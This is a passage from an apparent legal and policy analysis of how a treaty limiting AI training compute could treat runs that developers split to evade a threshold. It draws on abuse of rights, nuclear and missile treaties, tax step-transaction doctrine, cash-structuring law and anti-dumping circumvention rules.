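The doctrine of abuse of rights may go a little further. It allows a tribunal to stop a party from relying on a legal right that it acquired or used improperly. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case against Australia on this ground. The Australian government announced on 29 April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes (Dorsey & Whitney, *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia*, 2016). On 23 February 2011 Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a company in Hong Kong, whose investment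 treaty with Australia allowed investors to bring claims against the state. Parliament passed the packaging law on 21 November 2011, and the company served its notice of arbitration the same day (Williams, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*, 2016).

Each of these steps was lawful on its own. In its December 2015 *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility*, the tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration accepted that companies may restructure to gain treaty protection. It also found that the Hong Kong company had acquired the business before Australia passed the law, so the claim met the treaty's timing requirement. The company maintained that the change was part of a group-wide effort to streamline its structure, according to a case summary by IISD, a research institute.

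The tribunal still dismissed the claim. It held that the threshold for finding an abuse is high, but the test is objective and doesn't require proof of bad faith. An investor commits an abuse if it restructures to bring a specific, foreseeable dispute under a treaty that did not previously protect it. Conventus Law (2016) notes that the company would have needed to restructure before it contemplated any claim.

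A tribunal could draw the same distinction for split training. A developer that keeps all its projects small to avoid dealing with inspectors resembles an investor who settles in a country with good treaties. A developer that plans a particular model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and splits it into four smaller jobs to stay below a limit of 10^25 resembles Philip Morris. The tribunal could use plans, budgets and dates to tell the two apart, without deciding what anyone privately intended.

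But the tribunal only refused to hear Philip Morris's claim and didn't find that the company had breached an obligation. An accuser in a training case would want a finding that a state broke the treaty. That finding requires an obligation that the state breached, so the ruling in *Nicaragua v. Honduras* would again be an obstacle.

Abuse of rights would be more useful against a defence. Suppose a developer had divided its work to stay below the MIRI draft's reporting level, or to get inspectors to approve each piece. The tribunal could refuse to let the state rely on the freedom not to report work below that level, or on those approvals. The tribunal would still have to decide whether the series met the definition of a training run.

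### Counting rules for explosions

Cold War negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear tests, and they wrote the answer into the treaties. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. Without a rule on aggregation, a state could have set off two 100-kiloton devices together and called them two tests. A 1990 protocol counts two or more explosions at a test site as one test, and adds their yields together, if they take place within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second in total.

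Both countries also wanted to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. These explosions needed their own treaty because the technology of a peaceful device is essentially the same as that of a weapon, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) treats explosions as a group if successive explosions are no more than five seconds apart and straight lines of up to 40 kilometres can connect all their locations.

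This rule limits the gaps between neighbouring explosions, not the group's total extent, so a group can be very large. Ten explosions in a line, each 30 kilometres and four seconds from the last, would stretch over 270 kilometres and 36 seconds and still form one group. Each explosion must stay within 150 kilotons. The group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify each explosion and measure its yield, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

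The two rules can lead to different results for the same pair of explosions. The table uses the example of two 100-kiloton devices placed one kilometre apart.

| Time between the explosions | Weapons test under the 1990 protocol | Peaceful explosion under the 1976 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | One test of 200 kilotons, prohibited | One group of 200 kilotons, allowed only with separate measurement |
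| 1 second | Two tests of 100 kilotons, allowed | One group of 200 kilotons, allowed only with separate measurement |
| 6 seconds | Two tests of 100 kilotons, allowed | Two explosions of 100 kilotons, allowed |

In the 1976 treaty, aggregation mostly compensates for poor information. A distant observer may be unable to tell whether one of several nearly simultaneous explosions broke the limit. Once the observer can measure each of them, the ceiling for the group rises tenfold. Similarly, inspectors under a training treaty could add related runs together by default, but judge them separately, up to a fixed ceiling, if the developer opens its records.

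This rule would suit runs that inspectors only suspect of being related, but it would work poorly for runs that build on each other, because good records don't make the resulting model less capable. Links of time and distance would also work poorly for training runs. An explosion is over in an instant, but a developer can keep a checkpoint for years or send it to another continent. The developer could get round any rule about gaps between runs by waiting, so the rule would need a link that waiting doesn't break, such as reuse of the same parameters.

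### When an old missile becomes a new one

The further training of an existing model has a closer parallel in missile treaties, which had to define how much a state could change an old missile before it counted as a new one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the talks, SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was partly meant to restrain improvements in quality. Article IV(9) allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, which had to be light.

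The agreed statements in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* define "new" by comparison with missiles the parties had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of its warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed by more than 5%.

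The 5% limit would have been weak without the fixed date. Suppose a state makes each new version of a missile 4% longer than the last. Every version is within 5% of the one before, yet after five rounds the missile is almost 22% longer than the original. Measured against the 1979 baseline, the second new version already differs by about 8%, so it counts as new. SALT II also used a fixed baseline for missile silos. Their volume could grow by at most 32% from an "original" size, and a separate statement fixed the date of the original. Drafters would need to fix a baseline in the same way for a model that its developer updates every month.

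Even this precise rule led to a dispute. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type of missile, and in 1983 it began flight tests of another, the SS-25. It called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of the 1960s-era SS-13. The Reagan administration answered that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%, which would make it a prohibited second new type. The Soviet government replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. Soviet engineers encrypted data from the test flights, which made the figures harder to check. The administration called the SS-25 a probable violation in January 1984 and a violation a year later.

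The numerical rule narrowed the argument, since the two governments disagreed about a weight rather than the meaning of "new". But the key measurement was of a missile first tested almost two decades earlier, and no tribunal had the power to decide between the two governments' figures. A training treaty could easily produce a similar dispute over older models, because many developers never published how much computation they used.

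### The general clause in SALT II

SALT II also had a general anti-circumvention clause, Article XII, in which each side promised not to get round the treaty through other countries or by any other means (text published by the American Presidency Project). The contents list of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) has separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer, but the final treaty has no separate article on transfers.

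American officials said in 1979 that Article XII only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has. If they were right, a tribunal could find the same duty in a treaty with no such clause. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling on good faith in *Nicaragua v. Honduras*, unless the unwritten duty is only to read and perform the treaty honestly. In that case a written clause does add something, because it makes circumvention itself a breach.

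No tribunal ever applied Article XII of SALT II. The treaty sent compliance questions to a joint commission, where neither side could impose an answer on the other. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that the United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said they would observe it.

### Who is in breach when the runs take place in different states?

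Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in State A, moves the checkpoint to State B, and trains it with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP there. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the training in each state stayed below the limit.

Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles, on composite breaches, wouldn't solve this even if the treaty limited cumulative compute, because it covers a series of acts by one state. Under Article 1, quoted in the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*, a state is responsible for its own wrongful acts, so a tribunal couldn't simply attribute State A's half to State B.

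The answer depends first on what the treaty prohibits. If the prohibition covers only the computation done in one place, neither state is in breach. If it covers training any model past 10^25 FLOP, State B allowed the prohibited event to happen on its territory. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state that must prevent an event commits the breach when the event occurs. If the treaty required State B to prevent the result, it would be no defence that State B didn't know how much computation was behind the checkpoint. If it required only reasonable efforts, State B would have to show that it had at least asked the company where the parameters came from.

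State A is harder to hold responsible, because it had finished its part before the total passed the limit. Article 16 covers a state that knowingly helps another to commit a breach, so State A could be liable if it knew what State B was about to allow. But if only State A knew of the plan, and State B was excused because it did not know, there would be no breach for State A to have assisted, and State A would escape liability despite its knowledge.

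Parallel training creates another gap. A company might do one run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP in State A and another of the same size in State B, then merge the two sets of parameters on a small computer in State C. If responsibility fell on the state where the model passes the limit, it would fall on State C, which supplied almost none of the computation.

Arms control treaties dealt with part of this problem by widening the obligation. The 1976 treaty forbids each party to carry out, participate in or assist a prohibited explosion anywhere in the world. Article XII of SALT II forbids circumventing the treaty through other states. With similar wording in a training treaty, State A would breach its own obligation by knowingly hosting part of the work, even if State B had an excuse. The parties could also require every large checkpoint to come with a record of past computation, which would make it harder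 to plead ignorance. These rules would bind only the parties, so if State A had never joined, it could lawfully host the first half of the training, and the tribunal could only hold State B responsible for building on it.

### A number or a general clause

Drafters can settle the matter in advance by linking runs with a numerical test, as in the nuclear-test treaties, or by forbidding circumvention in general words, as in Article XII. Inspectors can apply a numerical test before training starts, and developers can tell whether their runs will be added together. But developers can also plan runs that fall just outside the test. Under the 1976 treaty, two explosions six seconds apart are not a group even if the same engineers planned them as one project, and under SALT II, a missile 4.9% longer than the original was not a new type. Numbers for AI training would also go out of date faster than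 numbers for explosions, since developers keep changing their methods.

A general clause against circumvention is harder to evade, but somebody has to decide what it covers. Under SALT II, each superpower judged the other, and an unproven accusation led mostly to diplomatic protest. Under the MIRI draft, an accusation could end in military strikes, possibly while the Executive Council was deadlocked. A vague prohibition could therefore give a government a pretext for attacking, and cautious developers might give up harmless training that a rival could describe as evasion.

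SALT II had both specific rules, such as the 5% rule for missiles, and a general clause, Article XII, to cover whatever those rules missed. A training treaty could do the same but attach different consequences to each. Inspectors would add together any runs that met a written test, such as training from the same checkpoint, and a total above the threshold would be a breach. If only the general clause applied, the first response would be a pause and an inspection, and no party could use force unless a tribunal accepted by both sides had found a breach. This would slow the response to new kinds of evasion, and a developer might use the delay to finish a model. The parties to a treaty that permits military strikes should probably accept that risk, because a mistaken accusation could do more harm than a late one.

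## How do tax courts decide that several steps are one transaction?

Tax courts have been treating divided transactions as one for about a century. An international tribunal wouldn't have to follow their decisions, but it could borrow their reasoning, because tax judges also apply a rule about one transaction and must decide where that transaction begins and ends.

Tax courts base most of these decisions on substance over form, the principle that legal effect depends on what people actually did, not how they labelled or divided it. In 1939, the U.S. Supreme Court held that tax administrators and courts are "concerned with substance and realities" (quoted in Keinan, 2007, *Rethinking Role of Judicial Step Transaction Principle*).

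### Mrs Gregory's company

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which in turn held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them to her, she would have received a dividend and owed a lot of tax. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out what she did instead:

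- On 18 September, she had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware.
- Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
- On 24 September, she dissolved Averill, which passed the Monitor shares to her as its only assets.
- She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

The Revenue Act of 1928 did not tax shareholders on stock they received under a "plan of reorganization". Its definition of a reorganization included a transfer of assets between two companies if the first company or its owners controlled the second immediately afterwards. The transfer to Averill met the literal terms of this definition. The appeals court noted in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) that nobody disputed that all the steps served the single purpose of reducing tax.

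Gregory lost, although the Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any lawful means. The Court set her motive aside and asked whether what she had done "was the thing which the statute intended". It understood a reorganization as a rearrangement of a business, and this transfer had nothing to do with the business of either company. Averill was a valid company, but it did nothing except pass on the shares. Gregory therefore owed tax as if United had paid her a dividend.

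The Court reached this result by interpreting the word "reorganization", without inventing a general ban on tax avoidance. An international tribunal could interpret "training run" in the same way under the Vienna Convention.

The method doesn't always favour the tax authority. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) repeats an example the Court first gave in 1873. A stamp duty of two cents applied to any cheque for $20 or more, and a man who owed $20 paid with two $10 cheques solely to avoid the duty. The Court considered this lawful. The duty applied to each cheque rather than to the total payment, and he really had written two small cheques.

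### Three tests for joining steps

Averill was easy to disregard because it did nothing. Courts have more trouble when each step has real effects of its own. American judges apply the step-transaction doctrine to these cases. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* explains it with a U.S. Tax Court analogy in which a taxpayer wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax effects. A court may ignore those stops. An IRS memorandum lists three alternative tests that courts use to decide when to do so.

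Under the binding-commitment test, a court joins two steps only if the parties were already legally bound to take the second when they took the first. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone had moved part of its business into a new company, Northwest, and offered Northwest shares to its own shareholders below the market price. It sold about 57% of them in 1961 and the other 43% in 1963. The discount would have been tax-free if "the distribution" had covered at least 80% of the shares. The Gordons had paid $16 a share for 256 shares worth about $26 each, so they faced tax on roughly $2,560. They argued that the two sales should count as one distribution.

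The Court refused to add the sales together. In 1961 Pacific had said only that it expected to sell the rest within about three years, without promising an amount, date or price. Americans pay income tax year by year, and the judges thought the tax on the first sale couldn't depend indefinitely on later events that might never happen.

The end-result test is broader, joining steps that the parties intended from the outset as one transaction, whether or not a contract required them. The U.S. Court of Claims applied it in *King Enterprises, Inc. v. United States* (1969) to the sale of Tenco, an instant-coffee maker. In September 1959, Tenco's owners agreed to sell it to Minute Maid for about $11.3 million, just over half of it in Minute Maid shares. Minute Maid merged Tenco into itself the next spring, although no contract required the merger. One of the sellers, King Enterprises, argued that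 the purchase and the merger were one reorganization, which would make the Minute Maid shares it received tax-free.

The Court of Claims agreed. Minute Maid's general counsel had been keen to merge the company's subsidiaries even before the purchase, and the merger offered savings and a large tax advantage. The record contained no express plan to merge Tenco until after the sale agreement, but the judges inferred one from these facts. They also found it hard to believe that experienced businessmen had overlooked the tax consequences. They read *Gordon* as a decision about one statute, and reasoned that if courts always required a binding commitment, taxpayers could escape the doctrine by not making one.

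Under the mutual-interdependence test, courts treat steps as one transaction if they depend on each other so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest. The wording goes back to a 1938 study by the tax lawyers Paul and Zimet, and courts now often cite the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Redding v. Commissioner* (1980). Steps can fail this test even if they belong to one project. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case, a buyer held options on three parcels of land and could exercise each one separately, depending on how much money Congress provided. The court treated the purchases as separate transactions because each made sense without the others.

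### One merger, different answers

The tests led to different results when McDonald's bought out a group of its franchisees, led by Melvin Garb and Harold Stern. According to the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982), the group wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. As a compromise, the group's companies merged into McDonald's on 1 April 1973 in return for 361,235 shares, which McDonald's promised to include in a public offering planned for June so that the group could sell them quickly. The group fully intended to sell but did not have to. A fall in the share price delayed the offering, and the group sold almost all its shares in October.

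If the merger stood alone, it was a tax-free reorganization, and McDonald's had to base its deductions on the restaurants' old, lower book values. If the merger and the sale were one transaction, McDonald's had bought the restaurants for about $29 million and could deduct much more. The dispute was over $566,403 in taxes.

| Test | Question on these facts | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Did a contract oblige the group to sell its shares? | No | Two transactions |
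| End result | Did the parties plan from the outset to turn the restaurants into cash? | Yes | One transaction |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the group have merged without a promised way to sell? | No | One transaction |

The Tax Court found two transactions and said it was applying the interdependence test. The Seventh Circuit reversed, objecting that the Tax Court had actually looked for a contract.

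The end-result and interdependence tests would also have given conflicting results if one fact had been different. Suppose the group had planned to sell from the start but would have accepted the merger even without a promised offering. The plan would still satisfy the end-result test, but the steps would fail the interdependence test because the merger would no longer have depended on the sale.

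A few years later the Tax Court judged a very similar deal in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987, published by Tax Notes). The Penrod family exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for shares in the spring of 1975 and sold 96,554 of them the following January. This time the judges treated the exchange and the sale as separate transactions, because they concluded that the family decided to sell only after the merger. Jack Penrod, who led the family's side, had never asked for cash and had not used his first opportunity to register the shares for sale. When he borrowed $2 million for a new restaurant chain that October, he still planned to keep about $2 million worth of the shares. The Penrods' actions were almost the same as the Garb-Stern group's, but their plans were different.

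Later regulations changed the merger rule that both courts applied, so these cases now matter mainly for how the judges combined the steps into one transaction.

In *Gordon*, *King Enterprises* and *McDonald's*, the taxpayer wanted the steps joined. Joining steps can help the person who took them, and it could do so under the MIRI draft too. A developer who pauses pre-training at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and later adds another 3 × 10^23 would want the two stages to count as one run. The total of 8 × 10^23 is below the main limit of 10^24, but the second stage, if counted separately, would exceed the 10^23 limit on post-training.

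### The British approach

British judges at first gave much more weight to legal form. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster*, which the House of Lords also decided in 1935, the Duke had signed deeds that promised his gardener and other staff fixed weekly sums for seven years, whether or not they worked for him. Those who stayed were expected to claim only the part of their usual wages that the deed didn't cover. The Duke could deduct payments under a deed from his taxable income, but not wages, and the Lords allowed the deduction. Lord Tomlin wrote that everyone is entitled to arrange their affairs to owe less tax. For decades, lawyers took the case to mean that a court had to accept each genuine legal step as it stood.

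The House of Lords abandoned that reading in *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The company made two matching loans and shifted interest from one to the other, so that one rose in value and the other fell by about the same amount. It claimed the loss on one loan and argued that the gain on the other was exempt from tax. Although every document was genuine, the Lords looked at the scheme as a whole because its steps had been designed to operate together. They found that the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss overall.

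After two decades of argument among lawyers, the Lords held in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004) that *Ramsay* had not created a special rule against tax avoidance. A Barclays subsidiary had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish state gas company for about £91 million and leased it back, and most of the money had ended up on deposit as security for the deal. The tax authority argued that nobody had really spent anything because the money had flowed in a circle. Barclays still got its tax deduction, because the statute required only that the buyer spend money on equipment for its leasing business, whatever the seller did with that money.

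Under *Mawson*, a court decides what kind of transaction the statute is meant to cover and then asks whether the facts, viewed realistically, fit. So a series of steps may count as one transaction under one statute and as several under another. *King Enterprises* quotes a similar suggestion made by two American writers in 1954, that the step-transaction rule may vary with the provision.

On the same day, the Lords decided *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution*. The parties had built a small risk of failure into their scheme so that the steps would not look prearranged. The judges ignored the risk because it had no commercial purpose and everyone expected the plan to work. If a developer left a slight chance that the last stage of training wouldn't go ahead, a tribunal following this reasoning could ignore that chance too.

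An international tribunal would probably find the British approach easier to adopt than any of the three American tests, because it relies on the ordinary rules of interpretation and a realistic view of the facts rather than a special doctrine. But it is less predictable, because it doesn't specify how closely the steps must be connected.

### Counting days on a building site

Tax treaties contain a numerical rule for joining divided work, which resembles a limit on training more closely than anything in the court decisions does. Under most of these treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. A building site usually counts only if it lasts longer than a fixed period, often twelve months. Companies therefore divided long projects into shorter contracts and gave each to a different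 subsidiary.

Article 14 of the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS* deals with this practice. (BEPS stands for base erosion and profit shifting, the movement of profits to places with low taxes.) It adds other companies' time on a site to the first company's time if four conditions hold:

- the first company spends more than 30 days there in total, but no longer than the treaty's limit;
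- the other companies are closely related to it;
- their activities at the same site are connected with its own;
- they work there during different periods, each longer than 30 days.

Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same people control both. Owning more than 50% of a company always counts as control.

Suppose the treaty's limit is 365 days, and three sister companies work on a power station one after another. Company A works for 200 days, B for 150 and C for 28. C's period is too short to count, so A's total is 350 days, and none of the three has a permanent establishment. If C needs 31 days, its time also counts. Each company's total is then 381 days, and the country can tax all three.

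The 30-day minimum spares companies from tracking every short visit, but it also means that thirteen sister companies could each work for 30 days, 390 in total, without any of their time being added together. The expense of replacing the whole workforce every month probably deters this more than the rule's wording does.

Work that overlaps in time isn't added either, since the article refers to "different periods of time". If two sister companies work there during the same 200 days, the total is still 200 days. This makes sense for a limit on duration, but a limit on computation would have to add work done in parallel.

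Article 14 doesn't define "connected". The OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty suggests looking at whether the same or related customers signed the contracts, whether one contract followed logically from another, whether the work was similar and whether the same employees did it. Another factor is whether there would have been a single contract if nobody had been thinking about tax. Only this factor concerns motive, so a company can fall under Article 14 by accident, for example because it brought in a sister company after its own engineers fell ill.

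### Does motive matter?

Under the principal purpose test in Article 7 of the convention, a taxpayer loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The authorities don't have to show that it was the only purpose or the main one. However, the taxpayer keeps the benefit if granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty. For example, a manufacturer that builds a real factory in a country partly because of its tax treaty can probably keep the lower tax, since these treaties exist partly to encourage investment.

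Article 7 can apply where Article 14 does not. The thirteen companies with 30 days each would escape the counting rule, but they would struggle to give a reason other than tax for replacing one another every month. The OECD's commentary has a simpler example, in which a company divides a 22-month construction project into two contracts of 11 months and gives one of them to a new subsidiary. Under the commentary, this arrangement would not get the benefit of the 12-month limit unless other facts explained the division.

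American law on cash reporting goes further and makes the splitting itself a crime. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and since 1987 it has been illegal to "structure" a transaction by breaking it into smaller ones to evade the report.

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, but learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A jury convicted him after finding that he knew the banks had a duty to report and had split the money to avoid it.

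The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority read this to require that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. It noted that people may split up cash for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. The dissenters answered that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse. They also thought that anyone who splits a payment to keep a report from the government already knows that the law regulates such payments.

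After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had never collected evidence that the defendants knew the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Many people who had already been convicted petitioned the courts. Within nine months, Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence. Since September 1994, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. The person who fears burglars is therefore guilty if they split their cash to prevent a report, even if they have nothing to hide from the government.

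Purpose has a different role in each of these rules. Under the end-result test, a court asks whether the parties planned to complete the series, and it doesn't matter whether they planned it to save tax. In *Gregory*, the Court entirely disregarded the wish to save tax. The principal purpose test and the structuring offence both depend on why someone chose the arrangement. For the tax rule, the purpose need only be a reasonable conclusion from the circumstances, while a criminal court needs proof of it beyond reasonable doubt.

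A plan is usually easier to prove than a motive, and it is more relevant if the law is concerned with the result. A 22-month building project is just as long if the owner divided it for engineering reasons. Motive matters more when the law punishes someone, or when the same conduct would be harmless if done for another reason. For a limit meant to prevent dangerous AI models, a common plan seems a better reason to add runs together than a wish to escape the limit, though evidence of that wish may help prove the plan.

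### Certainty and the freedom to choose a form

The main objection to looking past a transaction's legal form is that people need to know the legal effect of their actions when they act. *Gordon* relies on this argument, and *Penrod* concedes that a test of intention makes tax planning harder. With a binding-commitment test, a lawyer can answer by reading the contract, which is much easier than predicting what a judge will infer, years later, from a client's loan application.

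But taxpayers generally know what they are planning. The Garb-Stern group, for example, must have known that it meant to sell. Taxpayers who are unsure can often ask the tax authority in advance. Minute Maid did so before it merged with Tenco, and got an answer in about seven weeks. The binding-commitment test, which depends only on contracts, gives the most certainty to taxpayers with the best lawyers. Courts may have recognised this, since The Tax Adviser notes that they have seldom applied the test.

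Another objection is that if a legislature offers two lawful routes, a court has no right to force people onto the more expensive one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit took this view in *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017). American law strictly limits how much a person can pay each year into a Roth IRA, a retirement account in which investments grow tax-free. It also lets exporters pay commissions to a special kind of company that owes no income tax on them. The Benenson family's business, Summa Holdings, combined the two by paying commissions to such a company, which passed the money as dividends, through a holding company, to the Roth IRAs of the family's two sons. The accounts received millions of dollars, far more than the sons could have paid in directly.

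The tax authority wanted to treat the commissions as dividends to Summa's shareholders, followed by excessive payments into the accounts, but the Sixth Circuit refused. Congress had created the export companies purely to reduce tax, so they had no business substance for a court to find, and Congress had allowed retirement accounts to own them. The judges held that substance over form does not let the authority undo a transaction merely because it saves tax.

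*Gregory* can be reconciled with this decision. Gregory's transfer failed because it wasn't a reorganization in any sense that Congress could have intended, while the Benensons used the export company exactly as the statute described. The family still avoided the contribution limit, but the court left it to Congress to close the gap. A strict tribunal could treat a training treaty the same way. If the treaty expressly allows post-training up to a certain size, a developer who uses that allowance has a decent argument that the parties chose to permit the result, even if they didn't foresee how often someone would use the allowance.

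But a right to choose between lawful forms doesn't settle which forms are lawful. In *Gregory*, the court affirmed the right and then found that the taxpayer had gone outside the exemption. The objection is strongest where the drafters deliberately created the alternative, as in *Summa Holdings*, and weakest where the alternative exists only because they failed to define a word.

### Between states

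The reasoning in *Gregory* and *Mawson* would apply fairly easily to a treaty dispute, because both courts interpreted a text in light of its purpose and applied it to the real facts. A tribunal could also use the end-result and interdependence tests to examine evidence of whether somebody planned the steps as one project and whether a step would have made sense alone.

Article 14 is easier still to copy, since states have already accepted it in a treaty. An aggregation clause could use the same combination of a common site, related companies, connected work and a minimum size. But the convention lets any party opt out of Article 14. A state that opts out doesn't weaken anyone else's tax treaties, but if one country opted out of an aggregation rule for AI training, developers could move their divided projects there.

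Other features depend on the powers of a tax authority, which can often leave the taxpayer to prove the facts. In *Penrod*, the family won the argument over the merger but lost its deductions for an investment in a partnership because it couldn't show that it had made the investment. An international tribunal normally expects the accusing state to prove its case, even though the accused state or its developers may hold most of the records.

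A tribunal would also have to decide whose purpose counts. A taxpayer usually plans its own transactions, but a company may plan a series of training runs without telling the government responsible for them under the treaty. Under the principal purpose test, the tribunal could disregard the company's arrangement without deciding that the government was at fault. It would need separate evidence, such as official approvals or funding, to find that the government itself had intended to evade the treaty.

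Mistakes are also easier to correct in tax law than under a treaty. If a court wrongly joins two steps, a refund can usually fix the error, and if it reads a statute too narrowly, the legislature can change the wording, as Congress did after *Ratzlaf*. To close a gap in a treaty, states would have to renegotiate or amend it, and the country that benefits from the gap might refuse. If the tribunal's mistake had already led to the deletion of a model or an attack on a data centre, no later ruling could fully undo the damage.

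## How does trade law catch goods altered or assembled to escape a duty?

An anti-dumping duty is an extra charge on imports sold for less than their normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. A government may impose the duty if it finds that the imports are injuring its own producers. The duty applies only to goods that fit a written description, so a manufacturer can avoid it by changing the goods slightly or finishing them in another country. A developer could avoid a limit on training runs in a similar way, because the limit also depends on a description.

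In the United States, the Department of Commerce issues an order describing the goods subject to a duty, usually by their technical features and country of origin. A separate agency, the International Trade Commission, decides whether the imports injure American producers. Commerce also imposes countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies. In 1988, Congress added rules against circumventing both antidumping and countervailing duties (Dunn 2026).

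### The four American categories

The U.S. Code's *Prevention of circumvention of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* (2023) lets the Commerce Department extend a duty order to four categories of goods.

| Category | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Assembly in the United States | The goods are of the same class or kind as those under the order. Their parts come from the country under the order and make up a significant portion of the value. The assembly is minor or insignificant. |
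| Assembly in a third country | The same conditions, and Commerce finds that action is appropriate to prevent evasion. |
| Minor alteration | Someone has altered the goods "in form or appearance in minor respects". |
| Later-developed goods | The goods are new since the investigation began but resemble the earlier product. |

Most disputes about assembly are over whether the work is minor or insignificant. Commerce has to consider five features of the work in the country where it takes place:

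- the level of investment;
- the level of research and development;
- the nature of the production process;
- the extent of the production facilities;
- whether the processing accounts for a small proportion of the goods' value.

Even if all the conditions hold, Commerce may decide not to extend the duty. It considers the pattern of trade, whether the parts supplier is affiliated with the assembler, and whether shipments of parts have grown since the original investigation began.

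The statute lists no factors for minor alterations, so Commerce takes five from the legislative history. It looks at the product's physical characteristics, its users' expectations, its end use, how companies sell and advertise it, and the cost of the change relative to the product's value. The statute has a similar list for later-developed goods, but it separates sales channels from advertising and omits the cost of the change. A new product can escape the duty because of its extra functions only if they are its primary use and account for more than a significant proportion of its production cost.

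Commerce generally has to notify the International Trade Commission before it extends an order to assembled goods or to a later product with a significant technological advance. The Commission may then advise that the extension would be inconsistent with its original finding of injury. The statute has no such check for minor alterations, although Commerce has moved furthest from the wording of an order in those cases.

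### A quarter of a millimetre

The leading case on minor alterations is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Deacero S.A. de C.V. v. United States* (2016). It concerned steel wire rod, a coiled product that factories turn into wire. In August 2001, American producers petitioned for duties on rod from Mexico and several other countries. They said 5.5 mm was the smallest diameter mills rolled in significant commercial quantities, but asked for duties on rod from 5.00 mm upwards, apparently to leave some margin. The Commerce Department's order of October 2002 covered diameters of "5.00 mm or more, but less than 19.00 mm", and most Mexican exporters had to pay a duty of 20.11%.

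Deacero, a Mexican steelmaker, then invested in making rod 4.75 mm thick and exported it to the United States. The rod was 0.25 mm thinner than the order's minimum, a smaller difference than the 0.40 mm tolerance in the industry's standard specification.

In February 2011, American producers asked Commerce to find that the order as written covered the thinner rod or, failing that, that the rod was a minor alteration or a later-developed product. Commerce rejected the first argument because the order referred to actual diameter, according to an earlier ruling in the case by the U.S. Court of International Trade. Commerce also found that the rod was not later-developed, because such rod was on the market before the order. But it found that the rod was a minor alteration and extended the duty to it.

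The trade court disagreed in 2013. The rod was outside the literal scope of the order and had been commercially available during the original investigation, so the judge told Commerce to reconsider. Commerce reversed its finding under protest, and the court affirmed the new result in December 2014.

The Federal Circuit restored the duty. It reasoned that an inquiry into minor alterations is only useful for goods outside the duty's literal scope, so falling outside that scope can't be a complete defence. Deacero had argued that thin rod was already on sale in Japan in 1998, so it was a known product the petitioners had left out, not an altered version of the rod they had covered. The court answered that Japan wasn't among the investigated countries, and that the thinnest rod those countries made at the time was 5.5 mm.

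Two older cases show the limits of this power. In *Wheatland Tube* (1998), the order had expressly excluded certain kinds of pipe, and the Federal Circuit did not allow Commerce to cover them as minor alterations. Otherwise Commerce could have charged duties on products that the Commission had deliberately left out of its injury investigation. In *Nippon Steel* (2000), the order covered steel with no more than 0.0008% boron, and the court let Commerce investigate steel with slightly more. The judges in *Deacero* treated the range of diameters like the boron limit, because a number that defines what an order covers doesn't expressly exclude everything beyond it.

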